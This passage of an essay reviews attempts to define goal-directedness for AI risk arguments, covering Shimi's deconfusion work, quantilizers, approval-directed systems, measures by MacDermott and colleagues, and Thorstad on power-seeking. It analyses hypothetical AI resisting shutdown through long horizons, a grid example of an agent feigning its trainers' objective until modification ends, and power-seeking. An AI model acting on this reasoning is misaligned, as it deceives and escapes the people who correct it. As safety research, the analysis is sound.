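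The risk arguments are more helpful here. A thermostat makes no plans and can't stop anyone from unplugging it. Dennett also notes that such a simple device is easy to switch from regulating temperature to regulating speed, so little inside it determines what its goal is about. Whether a system will seize resources or tamper with its own measure of success depends on what its goal is about. A definition that includes thermostats therefore needs further conditions before it can support any conclusion about danger.

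One could reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the thermostat has very little of it. The review allowed for degrees, and *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, proposes a continuum that runs from simple dynamical systems through living things to language models. It also proposes experiments to test whether a system stores information about a goal or only appears to have one. This may be the sort of core Shimi hoped for. But a thermostat stores a target temperature, and it differs from a dangerous AI mostly in the other traits on Ngo's list, such as planning and scale.

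The risk arguments had also shaped some of the intuitions Shimi wanted to start from, as the test of far-sightedness shows. Shah's examples of AI that isn't goal-directed include assistants that care only about what their supervisor wants in the short term, though psychologists and Dennett would readily say that such an assistant has goals.

The link between goal-directedness and efficiency may have a similar origin, as the review noted. Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, proposed a system called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10 percent of actions, whereas a maximizer always picks the best one. She hoped that a quantilizer could run a successful paper clip factory without trying to turn the universe into paper clips. By the review's competence test, a quantilizer is less goal-directed than a maximizer because it is less efficient. But a factory manager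 who settles for a good plan has a goal just as much as one who insists on the best plan. The difference matters mainly to people who worry about what an AI might do to make a few more paper clips.

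## Shimi's change of mind and what the risk arguments require

In the months after his January post, Shimi tried to turn some of the review's intuitions into formulas. One formula scored how well a goal explains a system's behavior by measuring how far the system's actions depart from those the goal favors. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, noticed that adding a constant to the value of every action changed the score. Adding ten points to the value of every possible move in a chess game doesn't change which move is best, so it shouldn't change how well the goal of winning explains a player's moves.

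Wentworth thought this flaw came from a larger mistake. If several formulas give different answers but look equally good as measures of an intuitive idea, he argued, nobody yet understands the idea well enough to measure it. Shimi agreed after the two talked. He compared the requirements on a definition to a set of equations, and said it was misleading to present one solution as *the* solution when there might be many.

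In June 2021 Shimi published his own account of deconfusion, which he described as reducing a confusing idea to better understood ones "with an application in mind". The application determines which version of the idea to look for, much as a programmer writes a function one way for fun and another way for a product that other people must maintain. He was no longer looking for the essence of a concept, which brought him close to the conceptual engineering that Ngo had recommended.

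This account doesn't by itself contradict Shimi's January argument, because he counted anything as an application, even curiosity. Someone who is curious about what people mean by "goal" can reasonably start from intuitions. But Shimi wanted a definition to judge the risk arguments, and in January he had advised against starting from those arguments.

Shimi addressed the conflict in August 2021, in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*. He wrote "I was wrong" about his case against the backward approach, and thanked Wentworth for pressing him to start from applications. His earlier method had slowed him down because he followed digressions that he couldn't check for relevance, and missed research directions he would have seen with even a quick look at what the definition is for.

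### Four uses for a definition

Wentworth didn't expect to understand a concept well from fewer than three uses, and compared the process to locating a point on a map by taking several bearings. In his post, Shimi goes through four uses for a definition of goal-directedness and derives a constraint from each.

Shimi began with convergent subgoals, because an AI without them would let people shut it down. He wanted to define goal-directed systems as all those that could have such subgoals. High goal-directedness would then be necessary for convergent subgoals but might not be sufficient, so only a low score would indicate whether a system has them. To find this definition, he planned to list systems with and without each subgoal and look for what they have in common.

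This constraint is hard to check. Many servers run a small program that restarts another program whenever it stops. Together the two programs resist being switched off, but hardly anyone would call them goal-directed. They are not a counterexample if self-preservation counts as a *subgoal* only when a system pursues it for the sake of something else. But under that definition, a researcher has to find out why a system preserves itself, not just whether it does.

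The next constraint concerns optimal policies, meaning policies that no other could beat. Researchers who reason about AI systems with goals often assume that the system follows such a policy, which is convenient because the goal then largely determines the behavior. But nobody can build an optimal policy for most real tasks, and even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, isn't optimal. Shimi worried that researchers would waste time on problems that only an optimal system would have. Worse, they might wait for optimal systems before looking for problems that competent ones already cause.

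Shimi therefore wanted to replace the assumption of optimality with goal-directedness plus some degree of competence. The definition of goal-directedness has to cover competent policies that are not optimal, without covering every policy. It should also cover an average chess player, who wants to win as much as a champion does. He suspected, with less confidence, that goal-directedness has more to do with "really trying to accomplish the goal" than with accomplishing it.

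His third use comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a search that adjusts a neural network until it does well by some measure, called the base objective. The resulting network may itself search, for instance over plans, for whatever scores best by its own objective. Hubinger and his coauthors call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the problem of making its objective match the base objective "inner alignment". Suppose an AI learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and we can't tell which from its behavior until it meets a blue door.

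"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned system that searches internally and represents its objective explicitly. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Shimi thought this definition confused people and left out dangerous systems, since he expected some systems to have goals without this kind of search. He wanted the paper's arguments to apply to any goal-directed system.

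The last constraint is that approval-directed systems must count as less goal-directed than pure maximizers. An approval-directed system, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly, whereas a pure maximizer pursues one objective as far as it can. Christiano and Shah had both suggested that approval-directed systems are inherently less goal-directed. Their goal is more flexible, and they shouldn't develop the same convergent subgoals. Shimi shared this intuition but hadn't found a convincing way to explain it, so he made it a condition for any definition.

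This is the weakest of the four constraints. Shah wanted to know whether goal-directed AI has safer alternatives, and approval-directed systems are a leading candidate. If researchers accept only definitions that give these systems a low score, the low score is not evidence that the systems are safe.

### How far ahead a system looks

Self-preservation shows how much a risk argument can require beyond a system that tries to reach its goal. Suppose an AI gains one unit of utility in every period that it keeps running, and values each period γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Someone is about to switch it off. If it resists, it keeps all its future gains, which are worth

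γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ).

Suppose also that the AI loses ten units now if it resists. If γ is 0.5, the future is worth one unit, and the AI lets itself be switched off. If γ is 0.99, the future is worth 99 units, and the AI resists. The two cases differ only in how far ahead the AI looks. In both, it does what is best by its own standard, so "it tries to reach its goal" describes both equally well.

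Shah had this in mind from the start, since in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he described the misspecified goal argument as a concern about long-term behavior. Time also matters in the best-known mathematical work on convergent subgoals, by the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. Shimi hoped to use this work in his search for necessary conditions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains their theorems with an agent that can enter one of two rooms, where it will have further choices, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues showed that, of all the possible ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favor entering a room as favor shutting down.

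The result holds however little the agent cares about the future. But "at least as many" allows for ties, and an agent that gives the future no weight is indifferent between a room and the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues also made a more alarming conjecture, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they limited it to agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present.

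Deception requires a long horizon too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a small grid. The agent wants to reach corner B, but its trainers want it to reach corner A. It runs five times, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its objective to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice and waits for training to end, it can reach B in the three remaining runs. An agent that wants to reach B in as many runs as possible will therefore pretend to share its trainers' objective, whereas an agent that cares only about the current run will go straight to B and be corrected.

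Such deception can occur only if the agent's objective extends past the point where training changes it, the agent has some model of what the trainers are selecting for, and it expects the threat of modification to end eventually. An agent can try very hard to get to B without meeting any of these conditions.

This is a problem for Shimi, who wants goal-directedness to be sufficient for the arguments about learned optimization. It may well be sufficient for the argument about red doors, since almost any learned goal could turn out to be the wrong one. To make it sufficient for the argument about deception, he would have to build a long horizon into the definition. But then someone who only wants to win the current game of chess would not be goal-directed, although Shimi gave an average chess player as a clear example of someone who is. It seems better to treat the horizon as a separate condition,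 as Ngo did when he put scale on his list of traits.

### What remains of the January argument

Shimi claimed in January that the risk arguments use only the idea of trying to reach a goal. The off switch and grid examples count against this claim, because short-sighted systems also try to reach goals. Shimi didn't say which step of his old argument had failed. He offered the list of applications as his "best answer", and it is a good answer because it provides the constraints he had thought the risk arguments couldn't supply.

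But Shimi had also warned that researchers who start from the risk arguments will end up with words as unclear as "goal", and this part of his argument still holds. When he asked what an average chess player shares with a champion, he answered that both are really trying to win, which leaves "trying" unexplained. His condition on approval-directed systems is an intuition he couldn't justify. Researchers can use the risk arguments to decide what a definition must do, but they still have to work out what trying is.

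The four constraints also do not determine a single definition. Shimi compares constraints to equations, and these equations would still have more than one solution. One researcher could define a goal-directed system as one that searches over plans, and another as one whose behavior a goal predicts well. Both could adjust their definitions to meet all four constraints and still disagree about a system that neither had considered.

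### A measure built on prediction

Papers written for other purposes have since used methods much like the two that Shimi compared. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, uses an approach close to his forward one to define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They wanted a measure because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals, but they took the content of their definition from Dennett. Under that definition, a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behavior by supposing that it optimizes that function.

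Their running example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. To predict its moves, they assume that it does about as well at getting cheese as it actually does, and that its behavior is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for a blind guess. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, it is

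0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The prediction allows for any level of skill, so the measure covers competent but suboptimal systems, as Shimi wanted.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score has three properties they thought any such measure should have. Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score, which avoids the flaw Wentworth found in Shimi's formula. The score is zero for random behavior and highest for uniquely optimal behavior. It is also zero for any goal the system can't affect. They also tried the measure on a small simulated grid with a cliff, where the score fell, as expected, when they made the agent's choices more random.

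None of these checks concerns danger. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because they are equally predictable. An approval-directed system that always takes the most approved action gets the highest possible score for pursuing approval, so the measure meets Shimi's condition on such systems only if one scores them on some other goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a great deal depends on the choice of goal. They also warn that the score describes behavior in familiar circumstances and may change in new ones, which are what the risk arguments are about.

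One of their theorems is relevant to how far ahead a system's goals extend. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week. This helps people detect long-term goals, because they don't have to wait a week for evidence. But a system strongly directed toward tomorrow may not be directed toward next week at all, and then it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off the day after tomorrow.

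### Can anyone measure it objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their method also resembles the forward approach, because they test definitions against intuitive cases, many of them variations on the mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like a mouse wandering about. This is a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues, because their measure gives every mouse in that world a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so the measure can't distinguish wanting cheese from being able to get it.

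Rajcic and Søgaard make a better case when they ask what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to secure a meal for later. Each description fits what the mouse has done so far, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt there is a general way to choose between them.

They doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behavior. They trained up to 1,000 very simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But these networks don't plan or pursue anything, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether researchers could find the goals of a system that does.

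Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no description of the mouse's goal is uniquely correct, one description can still suit a particular purpose better than another. The argument about the off switch depends on whether the goal includes anything that happens after the shutdown, not on whether it concerns this cheese or any cheese. A description that predicts whether a system will resist shutdown is good enough for that argument, even if a biologist would choose a different one. Rajcic and Søgaard's position allows for this, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics in suitable settings.

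### What the power-seeking argument needs

Thorstad works backward from a risk argument, as Kokotajlo had wanted someone to do. He asks what the argument requires of "instrumental convergence", the thesis that different goals share some subgoals, such as gaining power. He isn't trying to define goal-directedness or rescue the argument.

Thorstad finds that common statements of this thesis conflate the claim that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power. He has many goals that money would serve, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would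 permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that the leading defenses don't establish this. One defense is that developers will probably build AI with the wrong goals. But an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a wrong goal without being a threat. The defense works only if the AI cares far too little about what happens to people, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs their welfare. Thorstad thinks either is unlikely for systems that understand morality as well as language models do. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every human tumors to cure cancer faster, and it said no for the right reasons. That is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when pursuing a goal.

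He has a better reply to the defense based on Turner's theorems. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffles of the rewards favor going there. If real agents would go, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead recognize that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do, and the theorem gives little reason to expect them to resist shutdown either.

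The risk argument may not need a claim about a wide range of agents. Thorstad takes his version of the argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says only that some misaligned systems will seek power. A few could be enough if they were very capable, but its proponents would then have to explain why people and other AI systems couldn't stop them.

Whichever version is right, the argument depends on what else the AI cares about and how much, as it did for the chess robot that leaves other people's property alone. MacDermott's measure wouldn't necessarily reflect these differences, since an AI that looks for a cure for cancer without harming anyone can be just as predictable as one that looks for it regardless of whom it harms.
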